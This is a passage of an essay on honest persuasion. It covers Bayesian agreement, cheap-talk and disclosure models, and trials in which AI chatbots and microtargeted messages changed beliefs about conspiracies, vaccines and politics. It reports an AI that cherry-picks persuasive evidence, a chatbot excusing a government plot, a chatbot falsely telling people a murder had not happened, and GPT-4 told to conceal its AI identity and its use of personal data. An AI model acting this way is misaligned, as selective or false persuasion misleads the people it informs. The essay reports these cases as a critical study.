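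Tailored explanation can resolve polarization of the chess kind better than a broadcast can. Showing Alice and Bob ten more positions in which white is winning would drive their views further apart, but one sentence telling them which colour Smith is playing would settle the disagreement. Somebody has to ask them why they disagree to find out that they need that sentence.

### Does a famous theorem promise agreement?

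In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot agree to disagree if they start from the same prior and update by Bayes' theorem, and if each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows his, and so on without end. Their opinions must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never described it to each other.

The theorem doesn't apply to listeners who start from different priors. If two people are 50% and 5% confident in a claim, the same clean study can move them to 95% and 50%, and they can know all this about each other without contradiction. Defenders of common priors reply that people hold different opinions only because they have had different experiences. If a woman distrusts official assurances because the army once lied to her town about a chemical leak, her low prior is partly a response to evidence. A conversation about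 the leak may do more to persuade her than another study, though it can't recover everything that shaped her opinion.

When people start from different priors, there is still reason for hope, though a weaker one. Kartik and colleagues prove that if two such people agree on how the evidence works, each expects better evidence to bring the other's view, on average, closer to his own prior. Both also expect their disagreement to shrink. So a ministry and a doubter can each have reason to welcome a better study, although they expect different results from it.

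Aumann's other condition also fails whenever a speaker has a motive to misstate what he thinks, because the listener then knows only what the speaker claims to believe.

### When the only evidence is the speaker's word

Most people never read a safety study, so the evidence they have is a ministry's assertion that the vaccine is safe. Let q be the probability the listener assigns to the ministry saying this even if it were false, whether by mistake or on purpose. If the claim is true, the probability that the ministry makes it is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio of the assertion alone is at most 1/q.

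If the 5% listener thinks the ministry would call a dangerous vaccine safe half the time (q = 0.5), its word has a likelihood ratio of at most 2 and can raise her only to 9.5%. If she thinks it would do so one time in twenty (q = 0.05), the ratio is at most 20 and she can reach 51%. For the ministry's word alone to bring her to 95%, q would have to be at most 1/361, and very few institutions are trusted that much by people who doubt them.

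A known policy of benevolent lying makes the problem much worse. Suppose a ministry mistakenly calls a dangerous vaccine safe 2% of the time. Its assurance can raise the 5% listener's confidence to 72%. Suppose she then learns that when the ministry recognizes a danger, it will still call the vaccine safe 30% of the time to keep people calm. Then q is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3, or about 0.31, and the same assurance can raise her confidence only to 14%, even when the vaccine is safe and the ministry is sincere. The policy raises q for every later statement the ministry might have had a kind reason to fake, and those tend to be the statements it most needs people to believe. If the policy is secret, q doesn't rise until someone discovers it, which is why Sidgwick wanted to keep his exceptions quiet.

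Other people's lies can hurt honest speakers too. The economics paper *Markets for Rhetorical Services* describes how pamphlets full of lies at first increased demand for a tonic, Dr. Shoop's Restorative. Customers then learned that any firm could make fantastic claims, whatever the quality of its product. They grew more sceptical as advertising spread, until the American advertising market essentially collapsed.

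An explainer can get past the 1/q limit with evidence that the listener can check. A liar can tell a nurse that hardly anyone has had a serious reaction, but he can't change her own hospital's records. What she learns from them doesn't depend on his honesty. A statement against the speaker's interest is also stronger evidence than an ordinary assurance, because he would be unlikely to make it if it were false. For example, q is much lower when a long-standing critic of the manufacturer calls the vaccine safe than when the manufacturer does. Appeals to authority may be weak for a similar reason. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that AI messages that appealed to authority were associated with slightly less persuasion in two sets of debates, though a correlation can't establish the cause.

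### What can talk convey when interests differ?

The listener's q depends on what the speaker wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what economists call cheap talk, where the speaker can lie without penalty and the listener can't check what he says. It shows that how much the speaker can communicate depends on how far the two want the same thing.

In the standard example, which appears in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker always wants the listener to do somewhat more than the listener would choose to. Suppose the severity of a flu season is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the ministry knows the figure. Citizens want their precautions to match the severity, but the ministry, for their own good, wants them to be 10 points more careful. If citizens believed its exact figures, it would add 10 to the true one. They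 know this, so they would subtract 10, and the ministry would then want to add 20, which means no exact figure can be credible.

The ministry can still credibly say "mild" or "severe", with the line between them at 30. Citizens who hear "mild" assume an average of 15, and those who hear "severe" assume 65. At a severity of exactly 30, the ministry would like precautions of 40, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers "mild" below 30 and "severe" above it. It therefore has no reason to lie, but it can't credibly be more precise. If it wanted people to be 25 or more points too careful, citizens could learn nothing from even these two words.

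Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that the speaker in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in, and that under some further assumptions the listener does better as the speaker's and listener's preferences come closer together. The result assumes the listener knows the speaker's bias and allows for it correctly. It holds whether or not the bias is selfish, so a ministry that wants people to be safer than they want to be has to speak as vaguely as a salesman with an equally large bias.

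Lying usually has drawbacks for the liar, such as a fine, the trouble of forging figures or a bad conscience. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such drawbacks to the model and finds that nearly every speaker exaggerates. Listeners expect this and discount what they hear, so exaggeration doesn't systematically fool them, but speakers who report the plain truth suffer because listeners discount that too. As the drawbacks grow, speakers stay closer to the truth. An explainer whose answers outsiders can inspect and penalize should therefore be easier to believe than one that makes the same promises in private.

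### When silence gives the speaker away

True evidence is more likely to persuade a doubtful listener when the speaker can hide facts but can't invent them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. Truth-in-advertising laws, or a demonstration the buyer can watch, stop him from misreporting the data, but he can withhold any of it. In equilibrium he reveals everything that matters to the buyer. Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently.

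Suppose, for example, that inspectors have rated a product from 1 to 5, with each rating equally likely, and the seller can show the certificate or keep quiet. If buyers took silence to mean the average rating, 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would show their certificates. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. Sellers with a 2 would follow, leaving only those with a 1 silent, so a suspicious buyer would learn the rating even when the seller wanted to hide it.

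The result holds only if disclosure is free and the buyer can tell that the seller is holding something back. If the seller might have no information and can't prove that he has none, as in the model of Kartik and colleagues, a seller with bad news can stay silent and appear uninformed. Buyers also need to be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they weren't shown unless they got repeated feedback.

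The listener must also be able to take in all the facts. When Milgrom limited the buyer to a fixed number of facts, the salesman showed the most favourable ones. This can make even true, checkable evidence nearly useless. Suppose there are ten independent studies, each with a 90% chance of a favourable result if the vaccine is safe and 20% if it isn't. A favourable study picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. But if the ministry looks through all ten and shows one favourable study, the ratio is only about 1.1, because even an unsafe vaccine has an 89% chance of producing at least one.

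Personal data helps a speaker choose which facts to show. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models a seller who knows a customer's tastes and shows her whichever of a product's two features she will like better. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, and the one she sees is worth 60. A wary customer knows the hidden feature must be worth less than 60, so she guesses 30 and values the product at 90. An unwary one assumes the hidden feature is average, so she guesses 50 and values the product at 110. Hoffmann and colleagues find that this kind of selection often leaves wary customers better informed than a randomly chosen fact would, because they also learn something about the feature they didn't see.

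An AI explainer can choose evidence for each listener as a good teacher would, by picking the study that answers her stated doubt. It misleads her, even with true evidence, if it instead picks the study most likely to persuade her and leaves out those that count against the claim. She may see the same study in both cases, so she needs to know how the system chose it. A speaker who can also decide which studies to run has even more ways to steer her.

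### Taking an expert's word

A doctor knows far more than a patient can check, and an AI system trained on the medical literature may too, but the patient can still check parts of an argument. Take the woman whose cousin fell ill a week after the injection. If the illness strikes one adult in 5,000 each year and ten million people have the injection, about 2,000 of them would fall ill within a year anyway, and about 38 within the first week. She can do the division herself, and she can look up the rate in a public register of diseases or ask a doctor she trusts. But she has to trust that hospitals report their cases properly.

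Checking some of the steps in an argument helps a doubtful listener a good deal, even when she can't check them all. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten separate steps and she gives each a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. If she confirms seven of them, it rises to about 86%. Arithmetic, logic and published records are usually the easiest steps to check, and she can check predictions if she is able to wait.

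Other claims don't break up in this way. A radiologist may see a tumour where the patient sees grey smudges, and no list of steps will enable the patient to see it. An overall judgement of a thousand studies has the same problem, as does the claim that the adviser left out nothing important, since checking the steps on the page can't reveal a missing one. For such claims, the patient depends on second opinions or on the adviser's record with questions whose answers she could find out. Two independent advisers with a q of 0.05 each could take the 5% listener to 95%. Two copies of the same AI system would make the same mistakes, so the second would add almost nothing.

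Every adviser has to simplify, and leaving out detail isn't lying in itself. A reasonable test is whether the full account would change what the listener believes about her question or what she would do. If an injection causes serious allergic reactions at a rate of one in 100,000, "Serious allergic reactions are very rare" passes for most healthy adults. It fails for a man with a history of severe allergies if he takes it to describe his own risk. "There is no risk" is false for everyone. A leaflet with room for only one sentence must give everybody the same simplification. A system that asks about allergies first can give most people the short answer and tell this man to speak to a doctor before he has the injection.

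## Does answering people's own reasons beat one good message?

If people doubt a claim for different reasons, a system that asks for those reasons and answers them should persuade more people than a single broadcast. Since 2024, several research teams have tested this by having a chatbot argue with people about something they said they believed. Some compared the chatbot only with a conversation about an unrelated subject, which can show that explanation works but not that tailoring it helps. Testing the effect of tailoring requires a comparison with a good general text on the same subject, and trials that made this comparison have had conflicting results.

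### Arguing with conspiracy believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They studied 2,190 people who described a genuine conspiracy theory and leaned towards believing it. They gave the model each person's reasons and rating and told it to argue that person out of the belief over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

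Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, a drop of about 20% from where people started. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the conversation ended. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

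The conversations also reduced belief in theories tied to political loyalties. Relative to the control group, belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points and belief in theories about COVID-19 by 11.8. The effect was smaller among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, at 5.8 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 11.

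A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments, and their belief in it did not fall significantly. This group was too small to support many other conclusions, but its response clearly differed from that of the other participants.

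We can't tell how much tailoring contributed to these results, because nobody in the 2024 experiments read a well-written general article about their own theory for comparison. The two experiments produced effects of 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), while one review of earlier attempts to counter conspiracy theories and similar misinformation found an average effect of 0.16. But those earlier studies often differed in more than their lack of tailoring. Some, for example, showed randomly chosen people an argument against a theory that few of them held.

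### What the conversation needs

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which parts of the conversation mattered. They randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of it in their first experiment and 903 to three versions in their second.

| Experiment | Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original conversation | Nothing | 10.9 |
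| 1 | Inform only | Told the chatbot to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Short replies | Told the chatbot to be as brief as it could | 13.8 |
| 1 | Debate | Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Declared aim | Told people the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Bare statement | Left people's evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
| 1 | Early rating | Took the first rating before people gave their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
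| 1 | No facts | Told the chatbot to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Original conversation | Nothing | 14.6 |
| 2 | Single message | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| 2 | Control | Had people chat about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Without facts, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, down from about 13, and the reduction in belief was roughly two thirds smaller. Source citations and precise details disappeared along with the facts, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

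None of the other changes made a detectable difference, but the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the original effect. A friendly tone might therefore have a smaller effect that the experiment missed. The sentence people rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating could have meant only that they no longer thought a particular photograph proved anything. In the "bare statement" version, the sentence stated the theory alone, and belief fell just as much.

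For the single message, the chatbot wrote one reply to the person's belief, so the message was static but still tailored. It kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a margin of error from 58% to 101%. Fewer people dropped out, 0.8% compared with 5.1% in the conversation. If we count everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded, the single message keeps about 82% of the conversation's effect.

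However, every treatment in *Just the Facts*, including the single message, addressed the belief that the participant had described. The experiments show that evidence matters and that most of the effect remains without a back-and-forth. They don't isolate the effect of tailoring, because no group received equally good evidence written for believers in general. Persuaded participants often praised the tailored facts and logic, but they had no untailored version to compare them with. The short replies contained about a third fewer factual claims and worked at least as well. This suggests that choosing the right facts matters more than including many of them, but it could also mean that a few strong facts that suit everybody produced most of the effect.

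Explanation can only partly remove distrust of the source. When the researchers pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, they found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more. But even among people one standard deviation below average in trust, belief fell about 10.7 points more than in the control group. PsyPost reports a related experiment by Boissin and colleagues, published in 2025, in which belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points whether the researchers described the source as an AI or as a human expert. If people had only been taking the chatbot's word, its reputation should have mattered more.

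In the "inform only" version, telling the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them did not detectably weaken its effect. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an honest explainer, because an instruction to persuade can produce strange arguments. A reporter for Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024) gave the chatbot passages about Operation Northwoods, a real Cold War proposal to commit terrorist acts against Americans to build support for a war with Cuba. The chatbot accepted that the plan had existed, but argued that it showed democratic oversight at work because nobody carried it out. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent who studies conspiracy theories, found this worrying because it protected leaders' legitimacy even when they conspire to deceive the public. A system meant to replace official deception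 should not make excuses for it.

### How many people stopped believing?

Most believers still believe after a 20% fall. Costello told Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) that "it's not a miracle cure". In the first 2024 experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory with the chatbot ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In *Just the Facts*, 16.5% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it after the original conversation in one experiment, and 23.1% did in the other. The rest were uncertain or still believed.

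If we treat the ratings as probabilities, the average believer in the second *Just the Facts* experiment went from 80.5% to 65.9%, or from odds of about 4.1:1 to 1.9:1. By Bayes' theorem, evidence would have that effect if it were only about twice as likely when the theory is false as when it is true. The evidence against a faked moon landing is much stronger than that, so the average believer must have discounted most of what the chatbot said. People's responses also varied widely. Of the 1,058 participants in the first experiment who explained their reaction to a version with facts, 474 had not lowered their rating.

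The sociologist Jaron Harambam told Semafor that the relatively small reduction in deeply held beliefs shows that social and political factors influence people more than facts do. Sutton objected to the researchers' claim that their results call into question theories that people adopt conspiracy beliefs mainly to meet psychological needs, such as a need for control. He argued that this claim misrepresents the theories and confuses what reduces a belief with what causes it.

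Sutton is right about the logic. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a shortage of aspirin doesn't cause them, and facts may likewise weaken a belief that someone adopted out of fear. The researchers concede that needs may play some part. But a ruler who says that only a lie would have worked is making a claim about what changes people's minds. If facts change enough minds, his excuse fails, whatever caused the belief.

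Harambam's point is a bigger problem for the alternative to lying, and *Just the Facts* contains some evidence on it. In the second experiment, among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the belief, it still fell 7.3 points more than in the control group. The effect was 9.8 points for beliefs that people rated as very important to their worldview and 14.7 for less important ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Loyalties may well weaken the effect of evidence, but they didn't eliminate it. The participants were people willing to take paid surveys, though, and committed activists might react differently.

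### Leaflets against chatbots

Vaccination is closer to what health ministries are tempted to lie about, and they already have general texts on it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who said their children hadn't been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and throat cancers, or that they weren't sure. The parents rated the importance of various reasons for not vaccinating. About a week later, the researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group saw nothing, and another read their own government's leaflets, which were about 600 words long. The other two talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was given each parent's top-rated reason. It answered one group in its usual style and kept to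 three conversational sentences at a time with the other. Both the reading and the conversations lasted at least three minutes.

The leaflets did at least as well as the chatbots. They raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, while the usual chatbot raised it by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. Given the margins of error, the usual chatbot could be anywhere from about 0.2 worse than the leaflets to about 0.1 better. After 15 days the leaflets and the conversational chatbot still had some effect. After 45 days only the leaflets did, and their effect had shrunk to 0.17.

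None of the groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who saw nothing. Sehgal and colleagues point out that 45 days may be too short, since a parent has to book an appointment and may have to take the child to a doctor. They also recruited fewer people than planned, so they could have missed a small effect.

Among parents who opened the second survey, 39 in one chatbot group and 33 in the other left without rating their intention afterwards, compared with nine in the leaflet group. The researchers estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each parent. If parents left because the chatbot irritated them, those estimates overstate how well it worked.

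A second trial found much the same thing. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with a CDC brochure and an unrelated chat among 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. The chatbot raised the intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale and a daughter by 7.7. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, and neither difference between the chatbot and the brochure was statistically significant. According to Sehgal and colleagues, an earlier American trial had found a GPT-4 chatbot better than the CDC's brochure, but parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot.

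Tailoring may help people with unusual worries. In the larger trial, the chatbot was more likely than the brochure to produce increases of more than 30 points. We would expect this if the brochure addressed common worries and the chatbot also addressed a few people's unusual ones. But Xu and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact, so the finding needs to be replicated.

These trials count against the premise that an AI system persuades more people than one message to everybody. But they don't justify a ministry in lying about the HPV vaccine, because Bok's test is whether there is a truthful alternative, and a good leaflet is one. Parents who were lied to would also still have to book the appointment.

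### A textbook and a fact sheet

Tailored conversation did better in two other comparisons, both against weaker texts. In the preprint *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) asked 375 people to rate 16 popular misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. Some people then had a three-round conversation about the misconception they believed most strongly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given their reasons for believing it. Others read a textbook-style passage of similar length about their strongest misconception, and a third group had an unrelated chat.

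Average ratings among the people who completed every stage changed as follows:

| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored conversation | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

Adjusted for people's starting beliefs, the conversation's lead over the textbook was 9.8 points immediately afterwards and 12.2 points at ten days. At two months it was 8.1 points and no longer statistically significant, with a margin of error from about one point in the textbook's favour to 17 in the conversation's. Corbett and Tangen overstate this result when they write that the two groups converged, because most of the measured lead remained and the trial was too small to tell whether the advantage had gone.

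The textbook was also a weak comparison, because its passages explained the science and addressed the myth only indirectly. Corbett and Tangen report in their own review of the research that a well-designed text that names and refutes a misconception often works better than an ordinary explanation. A government leaflet written to answer parents' worries is closer to that kind of refutation than to the textbook.

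An explainer has much less to work with when the subject is a recent shooting than when it is psychology. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments included 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views about the events. Some discussed their views with a Google model for at least five rounds. Others read a fact sheet with 15 sourced points about the event, and a control group debated whether cats or dogs make better companions.

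After the Trump shooting, people who discussed their theory with the chatbot ended up believing it 5.6 points less than those who read the fact sheet. After Kirk's murder, the difference was 6.5 points. By subtraction, the fact sheet reduced belief by only about one point more than the debate about pets did. The fact sheet's content may explain this better than its lack of tailoring, because the chatbot argued with people's theories while the fact sheet only listed what was known. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on facts than it does with older conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown and asked people what evidence would change their minds. A general leaflet could also explain why missing information doesn't prove a plot, but this one didn't.

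People again left the conversations more often. After the Trump shooting, 32 people quit the conversation about their theory and nobody quit the fact sheet. Under worst-case assumptions about who had left, the conversations still did better than the fact sheet after Kirk's murder, but for the Trump shooting the margin of error on the difference included zero. The chatbot also made a serious mistake in 34 of the Kirk conversations by telling people that Kirk had not been murdered.

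Officials often feel pressure to sound certain in the first days of a crisis. The chatbot weakened suspicions about the Trump shooting without claiming to know the gunman's motive, and without raising people's trust in the official account. If that result holds for other crises, officials can admit what they don't know and still weaken a rumour.

### One explanation per claim

Answering one doubt would be more useful to a ministry if it also weakened others. The evidence that it does is thin. In the first 2024 experiment, belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot hadn't discussed fell by about three points on average, and most of that drop remained two months later. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed it with the chatbot were less likely to say that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk did not significantly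 change beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church.

Outside conspiracy theories, changing one belief did not change related ones. People who gave up the psychology myth they believed most strongly kept their other myths, and parents who came to view the HPV vaccine more favorably did not change their views of flu or COVID-19 vaccines. A ministry should therefore expect to explain each claim separately.

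### Why the results differ

Much depends on how varied people's objections are. Suppose that answering a person's own objection moves her by m points and answering somebody else's moves her by n. If a general text answers the main objection of a share p of its readers, it moves the average reader by pm + (1 − p)n, whereas a tailored explanation moves everyone by m. The advantage of tailoring is the difference:

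(1 − p)(m − n).

Suppose m is 12 and n is 2. A leaflet that answers the main objection of 80% of its readers does only two points worse than tailoring, a difference that even a fairly large trial can miss. One that answers 20% does eight points worse. Parents' worries about the HPV vaccine are fairly predictable, and public health agencies have had years to learn them. The conspiracy believers in the 2024 experiments differed in both the subjects of their beliefs and their reasons, so no single leaflet could have answered them all. The quality of the general text matters so much because a better leaflet raises p without a chatbot, as the leaflet with both vaccine studies did for two worried neighbours.

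Extra time may explain some of the chatbots' success. Conversations about the two shootings took seven minutes on average, and parents chose to spend about 70 seconds longer with Sehgal and colleagues' usual chatbot than with the leaflets. But in the trial of psychology myths, the conversations worked better than the passages even though they were about the same length, and brevity didn't reduce the effect in *Just the Facts*. Time is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

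The trials also measured different things. A person can lower his rating of a conspiracy theory on the spot, without having to do anything further. A parent who rates her intention to vaccinate has to think about her child, the clinic and her schedule. A chatbot can tell her how well researchers have studied the vaccine's safety, but facts won't help if she has no time to take her child to the clinic. This may partly explain why the effect on vaccination intentions faded within weeks while the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted two months.

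To find out how much tailoring adds, researchers would need to hold the evidence, length and format constant and vary only whether the explanation answers the person's own reasons. Corbett and Tangen describe a roughly similar experiment with educators, which Dersch and colleagues published in 2022. Texts that responded to each teacher's earlier answers changed teachers' understanding more than a general refutation did. *A Chatbot Intervention for Reducing HPV Vaccine Hesitancy* (2023), the analysis plan for another vaccine trial, compares a personalized chatbot with a non-personalized one, which would separate the effect of tailoring from the novelty of talking to a machine.

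A ministry can use both a leaflet and a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues suggest using chatbots to supplement existing materials, for instance by answering questions. The ministry could send everyone the leaflet and offer the chatbot to anyone who still has questions after reading it. It could also use those questions to decide what to put in the next edition.

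## How much do microtargeted political messages gain?

Political campaigns used personal data to choose messages for voters long before chatbots could ask people for their reasons. After the 2016 American election, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target adverts at voters, and journalists have since written often about microtargeting's power to sway elections. If microtargeting is as powerful as people fear, a ministry that sends everyone the same message is giving up most of its potential influence, and anyone with enough data can gain that influence. Researchers have tried to measure the gain from microtargeting in several trials, one of which had ten times as many participants as the larger vaccine trial.

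### Gain over what?

The gain from tailoring a message depends on what the message is compared with. Suppose an advert written for anxious people moves anxious readers by 6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. If a good message written for everybody would also move them by 6 points, the tailored advert gains nothing over it. If a message written for some other type of person would move them by 3 points, and one from a human copywriter by 4, the tailored advert gains 3 points over the first and 2 over the second.

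As in the chatbot trials, the comparison that matters for the argument against lying is between a targeted message and a good general one, but many studies make a different comparison. For example, *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts that an AI system had matched to people's personalities with adverts that human experts had matched. People preferred the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time and the experts' 48.9%. This result can't show whether matching helped, because both sets of adverts were matched.

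### Picking from a stock of adverts

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, compared targeting with the best general message. In 2022 they showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video adverts about it. The two policies were the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, which is an immigration bill, and universal basic income. They then trained a machine-learning model on the results to learn which adverts worked on which people. In a second phase, more than 5,000 people each saw either the advert the model picked for them, the advert that had done best overall, a random advert, or only the basic information.

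Targeting on one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advert, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Targeting on two, three or four characteristics brought no further benefit. The 70% is relative, so if the best general advert moved people by 3 points, the targeted ones would move them by about 5. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

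Targeting messages by one characteristic can help even when adding three more doesn't. Suppose advert A moves Democrats by 5 points and Republicans by 1, while advert B moves Democrats by 2 and Republicans by 4. If the parties are equally large, either advert moves the whole public by 3 points on average. Sending each party its better advert moves the public by 4.5 points, a gain of 50%. But if A worked better on both parties, knowing a voter's party wouldn't help a campaign choose between the adverts. Knowing voters' ages as well helps only if older and younger members of the same party respond best to different adverts.

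Targeting therefore helps only when people differ in which message persuades them most. The same was true of leaflets and chatbots, where tailoring could add little if one leaflet answered most people's main objection. Earlier research on political messages suggests that such differences are rare, and that a message that persuades one group usually persuades others about as much.

In principle, personal data can't make a persuader worse off, because he can always ignore it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, argues on similar grounds that researchers should ask which kind of personalization works best and how much it adds, instead of whether it can work. But a persuader who doesn't know which message suits which person may use the data badly. Tappin and colleagues' model was trained on thousands of people's reactions, whereas a language model that writes a new message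 for a stranger has to predict its effect without any data on how people reacted to that message.

### When GPT-4 had to guess

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether GPT-4's political messages are more persuasive when tailored to the reader. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation, party and interest in politics. Most of them then read a message of about 200 words that argued for a position on one of four issues. GPT-4 wrote some messages to persuade anybody, tailored others to between one and nine facts about the reader, and tailored a third set to false facts. The researchers told the model not to reveal that it was an AI system or that it was using personal data.

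The table gives each group's average support for the position, in percentage points above that of people who read no message.

| Issue | General message | Message from true facts | Message from false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

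On average, the messages written from true facts did 1.4 points worse than the general one, a difference that could be due to chance. On China and NATO, they did significantly worse. Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

In the NATO results, the measured effect of microtargeting depends on the comparison. Messages written from true facts about the reader beat messages written from false ones by nearly 5 points, so the way GPT-4 adapted its arguments to the reader made a difference. A study with only those two groups would have reported a large gain from microtargeting, but the messages written from true facts did almost 3 points worse than the general message.

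Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The strongest case for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also be poor at predicting what particular groups of Americans believe. Or its training may have led it to reduce each group to its most common opinion, making its messages seem stereotyped. For example, a nurse's views about NATO may have nothing to do with nursing, so a message that brings hospitals into the argument could fail to address them.

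If either of the last two explanations is right, a better model could do better, and Hackenburg and Margetts thought their result might be a lower bound. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with two critics that this result had not ruled out the possibility that AI can make personalized messages more persuasive.

### Studies that found an advantage

One of those critics' own experiments had found a gain. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that messages ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles influenced them significantly more than its non-personalized messages did. This is the right comparison, but the 1,788 participants were split across seven sub-studies, with about 255 in each. When the true effect is small, a small study tends to reach statistical significance only if it overestimates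 the effect. As with the leaflets, the gain also depends on how good the general message was.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies of political adverts matched to personality, mainly to openness to experience, roughly an appetite for new ideas. People rated matching adverts as slightly more persuasive. To show what this could mean in an election, the researchers simulated 100,000 people and counted as persuaded anyone who rated an advert above 3 out of 5. Going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people, and going from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more.

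In those numbers, someone whose rating rises from 2.9 to 3.1 crosses the threshold and counts as persuaded, though hardly anything has changed. The ratings also measure how persuasive people found the advert, not whether it changed their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes, and cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how they donated to charity. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, adds that ratings in the personality studies varied far more between adverts, and between people, than they did because of matching. So a campaign would gain more by finding a better advert than by matching a mediocre one to its readers.

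Still, the advantage of matching has appeared repeatedly. In three more studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that matched adverts remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

### What an 81% increase in odds means

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate propositions online, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

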